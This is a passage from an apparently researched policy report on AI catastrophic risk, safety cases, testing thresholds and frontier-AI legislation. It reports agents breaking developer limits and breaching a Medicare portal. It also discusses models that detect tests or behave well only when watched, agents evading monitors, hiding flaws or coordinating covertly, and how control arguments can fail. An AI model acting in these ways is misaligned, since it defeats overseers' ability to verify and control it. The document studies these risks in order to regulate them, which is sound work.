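Experts disagree widely about the chance of an AI catastrophe, sometimes called p(doom). According to *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), the AI researcher Yann LeCun considers it effectively zero, while the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts it at 99 per cent. Estimates from surveys of larger groups are less extreme.

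| Who answered | What they estimated | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, because of AI | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| Expert panel, 2026, assuming slow AI progress | AI kills over 10% of people within five years, by 2100 | Median 2% |
| Expert panel, 2026, assuming rapid AI progress | AI kills over 10% of people within five years, by 2100 | Median 10% |
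| Audience at a Harvard event on AI risk | Extinction or severe disempowerment because of AI | Median between 40% and 60% |

The first and last rows come from *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), which attributes much of the gap to the kind of people who choose to attend such an event. The panel's figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute and concern a disaster that humanity would very probably recover from, so they are not estimates of existential risk. The median expert on the panel gave a 62 per cent chance that by 2050 AI would cause a smaller disaster, one that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage.

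In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, critics of AI Impacts' survey of researchers say that attention to speculative futures distracts people from harms AI already does, such as discrimination and loss of privacy. AI Impacts answers doubts about the survey's wording in its *FAQ*. The survey asked about extinction or something similar in four ways, and the median answer was 5 per cent for three of them and 10 per cent for the other. The result therefore doesn't depend on a single phrase, but the estimates could still be wrong.

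Individual estimates are even harder to use. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that many experts do not give a date, and that some mean only extinction while others include permanent loss of control. It gives the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's estimate as 10 to 20 per cent. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) gives his estimate as about 50 per cent, calls putting numbers on the risk "a daunting task", and makes no prediction of its own.

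Looking for the better-informed group does not settle the matter. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* found that many AI experts know little about the main ideas in AI safety. That might mean they underestimate the danger, or that people who were already worried are more likely to study AI safety. Track records don't help much either. A 2022 tournament brought together experts on various global risks and superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate prediction. The superforecasters were generally less worried about AI, but the two groups did about equally well on the 38 questions that had answers by mid-2025, according to *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

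These are good reasons not to base a law on any single number, but they don't justify leaving the burden of proof where it is. A regulator that permits a model worth $1 trillion, with $1,000 trillion at stake, is acting as if the risk were below 0.1 per cent, whether or not it has written down an estimate. The regulator only needs to know whether the risk is above or below that limit, not its exact size. Most of the disagreement among experts is about figures well above 0.1 per cent.

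The surveys, however, were about all future AI, while a regulator has to decide about one model at a time. If a total risk of 5 per cent were spread evenly over 50 releases, each would carry a risk of about 0.1 per cent, which is roughly the limit. Over 500 releases, the risk from each would be a tenth of that, and every model would pass. In reality, the risk is probably concentrated in a few of the most capable models. A regulator cannot identify those from a survey, so it needs evidence about each model.

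## What would count as proof of adequate safety

People who ask AI developers to prove that a model is safe usually want evidence that meets a standard set beforehand, as when a drug company shows in trials that a drug works. Nobody can prove with mathematical certainty that a machine will never do harm, so the standard has to define how much risk is acceptable and how confident the regulator must be that the true risk is lower. A safe model can still fail to meet the standard if its developer cannot give the regulator that confidence.

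### Affirmative safety

Wasil, Clymer and colleagues (2024), in *Affirmative safety*, set out how such a requirement could work for AI. Affirmative safety means that the developer must show risk to be below a set level, instead of others having to show danger. The regulator lists the harms it wants to prevent and gives each a risk threshold, the highest probability of that harm it will accept. The developer then has to show that the way it builds and deploys its models keeps every risk below its threshold. Wasil and colleagues give some examples:

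| Harm | Highest acceptable probability |
|---|---|
| AI systems escape human control, possibly causing extinction | 1 in 100,000 |
| AI-enabled biological weapons create a major risk to global security | 1 in 100,000 |
| AI greatly increases discrimination in hiring, policing or other fields | 1 in 10,000 |
| AI concentrates power to an unprecedented degree, without adequate precautions | 1 in 1,000 |

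These figures are illustrations. The loss-of-control figure is close to the break-even limit of 1 in 80,000 for a model worth $1 trillion, counting only people alive today. The concentration-of-power figure looks too lax if it covers a dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow.

A threshold also needs a unit, because a risk of 1 in 100,000 per model is different from 1 in 100,000 per developer per year. If ten developers each ran a 1 in 100,000 risk every year for a century, the total chance of disaster would be about 1 per cent.

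The developer can draw on several kinds of evidence, including behavioural evidence, which is about what a model does, and what Wasil and colleagues call cognitive evidence, which is about its internal workings. A "sandwiching" experiment provides behavioural evidence. A novice gives feedback to train a model on a task, and an expert then checks whether the model learned the task or learned to give answers that merely look right to a novice. For cognitive evidence, a regulator could give a developer 100 models that all produce the same answers, including some models that follow instructions only when they detect that someone is watching. The developer would have to identify those models using only its tools for examining models' internals.

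Developmental evidence concerns how the developer trained the model. The unreliable grading in OpenAI's hospital-data case is unfavourable evidence of this kind. Organisational evidence concerns how well the company protects its secrets, whether it has a good safety culture, and whether it could respond to an emergency. Engineers at Thiokol understood the danger to *Challenger*, but the company's managers overruled them after NASA officials objected.

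### What nuclear regulators ask for

Wasil and colleagues take nuclear power as one of their models. Its best-known safety goal, set by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, is that the risk of a reactor accident promptly killing someone who lives near a plant should be no more than 0.1 per cent of that person's risk of dying from all other accidents. A similar goal compares cancer deaths from the plant's operation with cancer deaths from other causes. Some AI papers misquote the first goal as a risk of death below 0.1 per cent. Wasil and colleagues do so in their main text but correct it in a footnote.

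The commission usually puts the risk of dying in an ordinary accident at about 1 in 2,000 a year, so the goal of 0.1 per cent of that risk is about 1 in 2 million a year. A flat 0.1 per cent a year would allow 2,000 times as much risk.

The public can judge a new risk by comparing it with familiar ones, and this method could extend to extinction. In *The precipice*, Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from natural causes, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, at about 1 in 10,000 a century. A limit set at a tenth of a per cent of that would be 1 in 10 million a century, far stricter than any in the table above.

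Engineers cannot count deaths from accidents that have not happened, so they also set a goal for core damage, an earlier event in which a reactor's fuel overheats badly enough to be damaged. A reactor's designers must show that they expect this less than once in 10,000 years of operation. Core damage need not hurt anyone. About half the core melted at Three Mile Island in 1979, but the containment building kept in almost all of the radioactivity.

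Designers reach such figures by multiplication. Suppose a plant loses its outside power once in ten years, its backup generators then fail one time in 100, and its last cooling system fails one time in 50. The core would overheat once in 50,000 years. Engineers can estimate such failure rates from long records of how often pumps and generators break. But the multiplication works only if the failures are independent. At Fukushima in 2011, an earthquake cut the outside power, and the tsunami it caused flooded most of the backup generators.

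The operating record of reactors provides a rough check on these calculations. The world's commercial reactors have run for about 20,000 reactor-years, and at least five have suffered severe core damage, or about one for every 4,000 reactor-years. That rate is worse than the American goal, though it includes old designs and countries with weaker rules. AI regulators have no comparable record. The closest equivalent of core damage might be an agent breaking out of the limits its developer set, which happened repeatedly at OpenAI over a few months in 2026.

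### A safety case for one AI agent

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) reports that companies in six British industries write them, and adapts the method to AI in six steps. Suppose a company wants an AI agent to spend a year inside its own network, writing and testing code for its next model.

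1. **Define the system and the decision.** The system includes thousands of copies of the agent, the software that monitors them and the staff who respond to alarms. The decision is whether to run all this for 12 months without an internet connection.
2. **Specify unacceptable outcomes.** "It will not cause a catastrophe" is too vague to check. The company replaces it with claims such as "no copy of the agent will leave our servers" and "the agent will not hide flaws in the next model".
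3. **Justify assumptions about the setting.** The company shows that outsiders cannot steal the agent and that an employee cannot quietly connect the network to the internet.
4. **Divide the system into parts.** One part might be a single copy of the agent together with its monitor.
5. **Assess each part alone.** Could one copy get past its monitor and out of the network?
6. **Assess the parts together.** Could several copies help one another, as OpenAI's agents might have done when they exchanged messages through a software repository?

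Clymer and colleagues describe four types of argument that the company could use in the last two steps. In an inability argument, the company claims that the agent could not escape even if nobody guarded it. To support this, a red team (people who look for weaknesses as an attacker would) works out how an escape might happen and designs easier tasks that any escape would require. The company then trains the agent to do those tasks. If the agent still fails, it probably lacks the ability to escape.

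Developers who make a control argument accept that the agent might escape from an ordinary network but claim that it could not escape from theirs. In a trustworthiness argument, they claim that it could escape but would not. In a deference argument, they rely on other AI systems, which must be at least as credible as human experts, to judge that the agent is safe. Clymer and colleagues expect developers to depend on these arguments in roughly that order as models become more powerful. They also rated 16 example arguments on how practical they are, how much confidence they could give and whether they would work for very powerful systems, and none got the top rating on all three.

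In an invented example, the company estimates a 1 in 100 chance that the agent tries to escape during the year, a 1 in 50 chance that an attempt gets through the network's barriers, and a 1 in 20 chance that staff notice too late. If these failures are independent, the combined risk is 1 in 100,000, which just meets the threshold. But an agent clever enough to beat the barriers may also be good at hiding, so the failures may not be independent, just as they weren't at Fukushima. If staff noticed too late in half of the cases where the agent got through, the risk would be 1 in 10,000.

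A control argument requires even more pessimistic assumptions, namely that the agent will try and that it will use its best strategy. On the company's original figures, the barriers and the monitoring would then reduce the risk only to 1 in 1,000, and the remaining factor of 100 in the company's case depends on trusting the agent.

Clymer and colleagues recommend that reviewers also read a "risk case", which is the best argument that the system is dangerous. They would have auditors keep checking the safety case after approval and withdraw the certificate if new evidence undermined it. The approval would expire at the end of the year, and the company would have to make its case again.

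### How much testing would be enough

Suppose a model fails with probability p each time somebody tests it, and the tests are independent. The chance that it passes n tests without a failure is

(1 − p)^n

To be 95 per cent confident that a model's failure rate is below a threshold p, a tester needs to run about 3/p tests without a failure, because a model with a failure rate of exactly p would pass that many tests in a row no more than 5 per cent of the time.

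| Failure rate to rule out, per trial | Failure-free trials needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 300,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | about 30 million |

If the model fails even once, the tester needs about 474,000 trials to support a rate below 1 in 100,000.

An AI company could easily run 300,000 automated tests. However, the threshold in the example applies to a year of work, not a single task. If the agents do a million tasks in that year, the risk per task must be below 1 in 100 billion, and the company would need about 300 billion tests without a failure.

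Aircraft makers have the same difficulty. Aviation regulators want a catastrophic failure of an aircraft system to be rarer than one in a billion flight hours, which is about 114,000 years and far too long to fly a prototype. Manufacturers instead test the parts and analyse how they could fail together, which they can do because they know why a wing breaks. AI developers understand their models much less well, so they have to rely more on tests of the whole system.

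The tests also have to resemble real use. Three hundred thousand small variations on 50 scenarios provide little more evidence than 50 tests. If 1 per cent of the agent's real tasks are unlike anything in the tests, and it fails on 1 in 1,000 of those, these failures alone would reach the overall limit of 1 in 100,000. Clymer and colleagues point out that users collectively may search much harder for ways to misuse a model than its testers did.

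#### Models that recognise a test

In 2015 American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had programmed its diesel cars to detect emissions tests and pollute less during them. More tests of the same kind would only have produced more good results. AI models may do something similar without being programmed to. In 2024 Wasil and colleagues cited evidence that models could sometimes tell when they were being tested, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models may do so more often than the company believes.

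Suppose a model always behaves well when it recognises a test, and it recognises 99 per cent of them. Of 300,000 tests, only 3,000 show how it behaves when it does not recognise a test. If the model passes them all, the tester thinks the results support a failure rate below 1 in 100,000, but they support only a rate below 1 in 1,000. The tester also does not know which 3,000 tests the model failed to recognise.

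Developers can make tests more realistic, or look inside the model for signs that it has recognised a test. Wasil and colleagues wrote in 2024 that research on models' internal workings could not yet meaningfully strengthen a safety argument. Developers have learned a good deal since, but a regulator should still want developers to pass something like the test with 100 models before relying on such methods.

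### When the safety argument is wrong

A company may calculate a tiny risk and be mistaken about something basic. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg (2010) gave a formula for this in *Probing the Improbable*. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the safety argument is sound, then

P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A)

The company's figure is only P(X given A), the risk if its argument is right. Suppose the company puts the risk from the agent at 1 in a million. The regulator thinks there is a 1 in 10 chance that the argument has a serious flaw, in which case the risk would be 1 in 100. The total risk is then about 1 in 1,000, a thousand times the company's figure. Even if the company refined its calculation until it reached 1 in a trillion, the total would hardly change.

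| Chance that the argument is flawed | Total risk, if a flaw means a risk of 1 in 100 | Total risk, if a flaw means a risk of 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 92,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 9,900 | 1 in 500,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 91,000 | 1 in 910,000 |

Only two of these six totals are below 1 in 100,000, and in both, a flawed argument would still leave a fairly low risk. So the company should reduce the risk that would remain if its argument is flawed. It could run the agent on computers that hold nothing valuable, with a switch that cuts the power. It could also offer a second argument that does not depend on the first. If each argument has a 1 in 10 chance of being flawed, and the flaws are unrelated, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in 100.

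Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that it had missed a gap in one of its classifiers (programs that screen for dangerous requests or answers) for 11 months, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's reading of the company's report for security specialists. During those months, any argument that assumed full coverage would have had a false premise, however careful its arithmetic.

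### Igniting the air and starting the collider

Physicists have more than once had to argue that a test would not destroy the world before running it for the first time. In 1942 Edward Teller suggested that an atomic bomb might heat the air enough to fuse nitrogen nuclei, and that the reaction might spread through the whole atmosphere. Hans Bethe soon found mistakes in Teller's assumptions. The main argument against ignition was that hot air would radiate energy away faster than fusion could supply it, so any burning would die out.

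The test went ahead in July 1945. In a secret report the following year, Teller and two colleagues, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin, concluded that a self-sustaining reaction was unlikely at any temperature, but that the complexity of the argument and the lack of experiments behind it made further work "highly desirable". The novelist Pearl Buck reported in 1959 that Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, had told her he would have stopped if the chance of disaster were above roughly three in a million. If Buck's account is right, a small group of officials applied a risk threshold to everyone on Earth without telling the public.

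They were right about the atmosphere. Nine years later, American weapons scientists expected the hydrogen bomb in the Castle Bravo test to yield about 6 million tons of TNT. It yielded 15 million, because they had assumed that one form of lithium in the fuel would barely react. The fallout sickened people in the Marshall Islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. These were excellent scientists working in a field they had largely invented, and they still made the kind of error that the formula allows for.

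CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, first switched on the Large Hadron Collider in 2008. Some people feared that its collisions might create a tiny black hole that would swallow the Earth. CERN's physicists answered that cosmic rays had been striking the Earth with at least as much energy for billions of years. But anything a cosmic ray created would probably shoot straight through the planet, while a black hole from the collider might be slow enough to stay. Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano closed this gap in 2008 by looking at white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop even fast-moving black holes. Astronomers can see such stars that have survived for billions of years. This evidence also avoids survivorship bias, because people could observe the disappearance of a star but not the destruction of the Earth.

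AI developers have no theory as well tested as the one CERN relied on, and no billion-year record of the same events occurring in nature. Their nearest substitute is experience with older, weaker models. But they could copy CERN's physicists, who published their reasoning so outsiders could look for gaps before the collider started.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's risk reports are among the closest things to a safety case that any AI company has published. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) judged that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of the company's deployed models acting on their own in ways that contributed to a catastrophe. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic also meant this assessment to cover future models within a stated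 scope. By August 2026, the company had raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low".

The August report makes eight claims in its case on misalignment, most of which fit the types of argument that Clymer and colleagues describe. Anthropic claims that its models are unlikely to be concealing strong abilities, which is an inability argument. It also claims that it is very unlikely to have missed severe misalignment affecting everything a model does, which is a trustworthiness argument. Its control argument is that its safeguards would be likely to prevent a catastrophe from the misalignment it knows about. For pervasive misalignment that it has missed, it says only that the safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent one. Anthropic also claims to have thought of enough of the ways in which things could go wrong.

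Anthropic supports its claim that undetected misalignment is "very unlikely" with four lines of evidence, including experience with earlier models and its own assessment of the current ones. None of the four is graded stronger than "unlikely" on its own, so the claim depends on combining them. That is reasonable if the four are independent, but less so if one thing, such as a model that is good at concealment, could mislead the company in several of them at once.

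Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed this case for METR that October. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk from its models as of July was low. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

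Jurkovic and colleagues therefore relied mostly on inability, the one type of argument in the safety case that weakens as models improve. It may already be weakening elsewhere in the report. The blogger who covered the report noted that Anthropic's best task-based tests of whether its models could automate research had saturated, meaning that the models now do so well on the tests that the results can no longer show what the models cannot do.

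The review was fairly light. It drew only on the internal version of the report, without the wider access that METR later received. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions.

METR had reached a similar verdict in May about a different risk, that an Anthropic model might cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed that this risk was very low, but said it would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's February report alone. In one place the company had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". METR relied mainly on later evidence, including its own tests of the model.

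On both occasions METR agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence for it inadequate. Under a voluntary system that finding is a criticism, but if Anthropic had borne a legal burden of proof, a regulator could have refused approval because of it. A regulator could reasonably block a model even if independent experts think it is probably safe. Someone who puts the risk at 1 in 1,000 could honestly call it "low", and a regulator with a threshold of 1 in 100,000 would need much more than a best guess.

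### Mathematical guarantees

Some researchers want developers to prove mathematically that a system has certain properties, instead of inferring them from tests. Wasil and colleagues divide the task into finding a statement that would be evidence of safety if true, and then proving it. Computers can check proofs too long for any person to follow, and AI systems are increasingly able to find them. Choosing the statement is probably harder, because nobody knows how to write "this model will not help anyone make a biological weapon" in mathematical terms.

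Researchers have proved some narrower properties, such as certified robustness, which guarantees that a model's output will stay the same when its input changes slightly, for example by a few pixels in a picture. Wasil and colleagues found few such guarantees for frontier models. Proofs about the software and hardware around a model are more promising. In the example, the company might prove that no program running inside its network can open a connection to the outside, whatever the agent writes.

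Even a correct proof depends on its assumptions. In 2018 researchers disclosed Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws that let programs read protected data by exploiting how processors save time. A proof that software kept the data separate would not have ruled out these attacks if it assumed an ideal processor. A proof can reduce the risk to zero if its argument is sound, but there is still a chance that the argument is unsound. Proofs are most useful alongside other safeguards, such as human review and monitoring programs, because they are unlikely to fail for the same reasons.

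### Is a standard that nobody can meet a ban?

If no developer can show that its risk is below 1 in 100,000, requiring that proof would halt frontier AI. *Taking control* (Miotti, 2025) comes close to conceding this. It calls for developers to give affirmative evidence of safety before dangerous experiments, and also says that no AI company has produced safeguards that provably remove dangerous abilities or a plan that provably minimises the risk of extinction. Miotti would not regret such a halt, because the paper also proposes a worldwide cap on the computing power used to train a model, exempting only a single international project.

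Opponents can fairly object that a legislature should vote on a ban openly rather than pass one disguised as a test. An impossible standard also gives developers no reason to improve, since a company that cut its risk by 90% would still fail. And if the law requires a figure that nobody can support, companies will produce one anyway, and officials who do not want to shut down an industry will be under pressure to accept it.

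The objection is weaker for systems that are less capable or more closely confined. A developer can show that a weak model cannot cause a catastrophe, and can make a stronger case for an agent in a closed network than for the same agent on the open internet. The standard would then act as a ban on some models in some settings, which is what the law was meant to do if nobody can say whether those models are safe there.

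A lower standard would be easier to meet. Clymer and colleagues use 0.1 per cent as an example of an acceptable risk for catastrophes that might kill thousands of people. But if each release carried that risk of extinction, 20 releases would carry a total risk of about 2 per cent, which few voters would knowingly accept. Developers may currently be able to demonstrate much less safety than the public would want.

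Nuclear regulators have partly solved this problem. The American commission uses its safety goals to guide its detailed rules, and a plant normally has to comply with those rules, not prove that it meets the goals. An AI regulator could likewise keep 1 in 100,000 as its aim and require measures that companies can carry out, such as closed networks for training and monitors that independent testers have tried to fool. Clymer and colleagues also suggest turning safety cases into fixed standards where possible. But a company could then obey every rule while running a model that nobody has shown to be safe, so a regulator should also ask for a safety case for the most capable models.

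### Who sets the threshold

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 AI companies promised to define the thresholds at which severe risks from their models would become intolerable. At the same summit, 27 countries and the European Union said they intended to define thresholds too (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025, *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*). The companies have mostly chosen capability thresholds, which depend on what a model can do, rather than risk thresholds, which depend on how likely a harm is. Developers find capabilities easier to test. But anyone who calls for extra safeguards only once a model has a certain capability has implicitly decided how much risk to tolerate.

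*The Conscience Fallacy* gives the example of Meta, which has committed to go ahead with a model only if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels", and which decides for itself what is acceptable. An international safety standard instead ties the tolerable level of risk to society's current values. Anthropic's August report describes changes to two of the company's thresholds, for automating AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. A company may have good reasons to revise its thresholds as it learns more, but outsiders will find the changes hard to trust.

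A company that sets its own safety threshold can also decide what happens when it cannot meet that threshold. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) recounts a public exchange between Nathan Calvin, who scrutinises AI companies professionally, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Calvin objected that the company's latest safety policy had abandoned its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop if it could not give enough assurance about risk. Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility. Miotti had complained in 2025 that companies' policies let them break their own rules if they thought a competitor was being more reckless.

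The companies can reply that governments also promised thresholds at Seoul, and that someone had to start. Developers also know best which tests are feasible. Raman and colleagues warn that a regulator would also struggle to draw a clear line, because estimates for rare and unprecedented events may span a very wide range. If credible estimates for a model ran from 1 in a million to 1 in 1,000, a threshold of 1 in 100,000 would fall within that range. They recommend wide margins of safety and "good, not perfect" thresholds that officials, companies and the public work out together.

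Developers' expertise is a reason for them to supply the evidence, and perhaps to propose the tests, but it gives them no special authority over how much danger other people should have to accept. A legislature can decide that without knowing how any model works, much as the nuclear commission decided how much risk was acceptable by comparing a reactor's risks with those people already faced.

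## Forms of regulation in advance, from disclosure to prohibition

After a legislature decides how much risk to accept, it must still decide what a developer may do while nobody knows whether its model meets that limit. The law could let the developer proceed after publishing its plans, or make the developer wait, possibly forever, until an authority is satisfied. The table orders current laws and bills by how much of the burden of proof they place on the developer.

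| Form | Example | Status in December 2026 | What the developer must do | If the evidence of safety is insufficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety plans | California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | California's in force, New York's due to start on 1 January 2027 | Publish its plans and follow them | It may go ahead |
| Mandatory risk assessment | EU AI Act | In force | Assess and reduce the risks, and answer to the European Commission | It may go ahead until the Commission steps in |
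| Government testing | US order of 2 June 2026 | In force, but voluntary | Nothing, though it may let officials test the model | It may go ahead |
| Power to block | FRONTIER Act | Introduced in July, since revised | Satisfy an independent verifier | It may go ahead unless the government can justify an order |
| Federal standards with power to block | SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Pass the government's own tests | The commerce secretary may block the model |
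| Prior approval | MONITOR Act | Introduced on 3 December | Obtain approval before release | The model stays unreleased |
| Prohibition | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Introduced in September | Obtain a permit to work on advanced AI at all | The work is illegal |

The last four are proposals before the US Congress. Any bill not enacted before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

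### Publishing safety plans

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers developers who train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and places heavier duties on those with over $500 million in annual revenue. These larger developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe, meaning an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. They must also publish a report on each new model before or when they release it, and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from using their models internally.

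New York's RAISE Act is similar but gives companies 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California normally allows 15 days. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would also have banned the release of any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed that ban. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on requiring developers to write and publish safety frameworks, even though the federal government has opposed state regulation of frontier AI.

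Neither law requires a developer to show that its model is safe. A developer breaks California's law if it publishes nothing, misleads people about the risks or ignores its own framework, and the penalty is at most $1 million per violation. A developer that honestly described weak safeguards, and applied them, would comply. But the law does make voluntary promises enforceable, and a developer that weakens its framework must publish the change and its reasons within 30 days.

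The duty to report incidents is narrow. In California, a loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, so OpenAI's breach of the Medicare portal probably would not have qualified on that ground.

### Mandatory risk assessment

Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10^25 operations to train it, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that the model will reach it. The developer must also assess and reduce the systemic risks, protect the model from theft, report serious incidents, and test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave.

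The developer does not need permission to release the model. It decides for itself whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and if it has signed the EU's code of practice, it sends the Commission a report explaining why. If the Commission finds the evidence inadequate, it can test the model itself, demand further safeguards, or have the model restricted or withdrawn from the European market. It can also fine the developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

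Like the American drug law of 1938, the AI Act makes a company produce evidence but lets it sell unless officials object. The 1938 law also made the company wait 60 days before selling, and the AI Act has no equivalent waiting period.

### Government testing before release

The US government relies on agreements with developers to test frontier models. These agreements allow CAISI, its AI testing centre within the federal standards agency NIST, to evaluate models before the public can use them.

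The White House order of 2 June 2026 added a second route for models with advanced hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify. Their developers may give the government access for up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners", who receive the model ahead of the public. The order gives the government no power to stop a release, even if the testers find something alarming.

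Section 3(c) of the order adds that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence or clearance for new models. Officials therefore cannot cite the order as authority for licensing, but Congress could still require it. According to Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026), the White House added the clause and cut the review period from 90 days to 30 after Trump pulled a draft in May. The article's main criticism is that a voluntary system cannot bind a developer that is reckless or later decides not to cooperate.

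Regulation could make testing compulsory and still let the developer decide whether to release a model. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) examines such a proposal, which OpenAI published in June. Developers would have to submit their models for testing, but the tester could not block a release, and developers could go ahead once a deadline had passed. The government would learn more than it does now, but an inconclusive test would not prevent a model's release.

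#### What the Super Intelligence Force requires

The White House has asked for more since June. In late September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", a four-point plan built around independent audits and internal controls (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). At about the same time, President Trump signed an order replacing the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The task force that oversees the commitments is called the Super Intelligence Force.

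The task force adopted its charter on 15 October and gave itself 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to decide how the government should handle the technology. Its leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" of incidents. One of them, the defence undersecretary Emil Michael, is to build a reporting system. But according to a White House account cited in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), the meeting did not cover any new laws or rules.

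On 3 December the task force and the companies agreed on deadlines. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies are to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December, and that control standards and board reviews are to follow in January. The news site Semafor called the underlying accord "nonbinding", according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026).

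On the public record, the task force has set expectations and dates but no legal requirement. Some observers think practice is already stricter than this. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, remark in passing that a law requiring approval before release would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. A note by the law firm Ropes & Gray, *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), describes the June order in its full title as a voluntary framework "with mandatory implications".

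They may be right, since a company that wants federal contracts and the president's goodwill could find it hard to refuse an invitation to have its model tested. Outsiders cannot check, because the testing framework was still secret when CBS News reported on it. Informal approval would also be a poor substitute for legal approval, because it could delay a model without giving the public any evidence or the company any right of appeal, and officials could drop it whenever they liked.

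### Power to block a model

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan were among the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act when it reached the House on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Trahan has since revised the bill, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new version. The details below describe the July version and come from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

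The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require the largest developers to hire an independent verification organisation, licensed by the government, and give it access to their unredacted records at any time. The verifier would judge whether the developer had achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the Act defines as enough mitigation to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This is essentially the break-even rule, and it has the same limitation, because a model could pass even when society would do better to wait.

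A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer the model to the secretary of commerce, who could suspend its development, release or internal use. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, so the two together could last 135 days before the secretary had to make a fresh finding. Violations could carry penalties of up to $10 million a day, and wilful violations would be crimes.

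At a hearing, the secretary would have to justify the order. A developer's failure to show that its model was safe would not be enough. The government would be in much the same position as in the Banbar case, though with far better access to the evidence.

The bill's thresholds also leave a gap. A developer would have to publish a safety framework only if it had over $50 million in revenue and had spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years. It would need a verifier only if it had over $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. A company that had spent $20 billion on a model for internal use, and sold almost nothing, would escape both duties. It would still have to report safety incidents, including any loss of control, and the secretary could issue an emergency order against it. But without a verifier inside the company, the secretary might not learn of the danger in time.

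#### Federal standards

The SAFE AI Act would put more of the burden on the developer. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, quotes the bill's Republican sponsor, Celeste Maloy, as wanting developers to show that "they've done their homework" before wide release. Hashim and colleagues write that, under the draft, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before both internal and external deployment. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and the commerce secretary could block one that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

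The regulator could also limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities, or how much the developer puts into building them, and require a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let the regulator ban fully automated AI research. A limit that the regulator adjusts as it learns is close to the adaptive speed limit that Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend.

Hashim and colleagues think the draft's biggest weakness is that most of it would take effect only after 18 months, though the emergency powers would start almost immediately. If models kept improving at the doubled pace METR estimated at Anthropic, they would advance as much in those 18 months as they used to in three years.

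In September, Senate leaders were negotiating a separate bill that would require developers to design models with the aim of preventing catastrophe. The bill would let the government block certain unsafe models, and companies could challenge those decisions in court. The negotiators disagreed about who should test the models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

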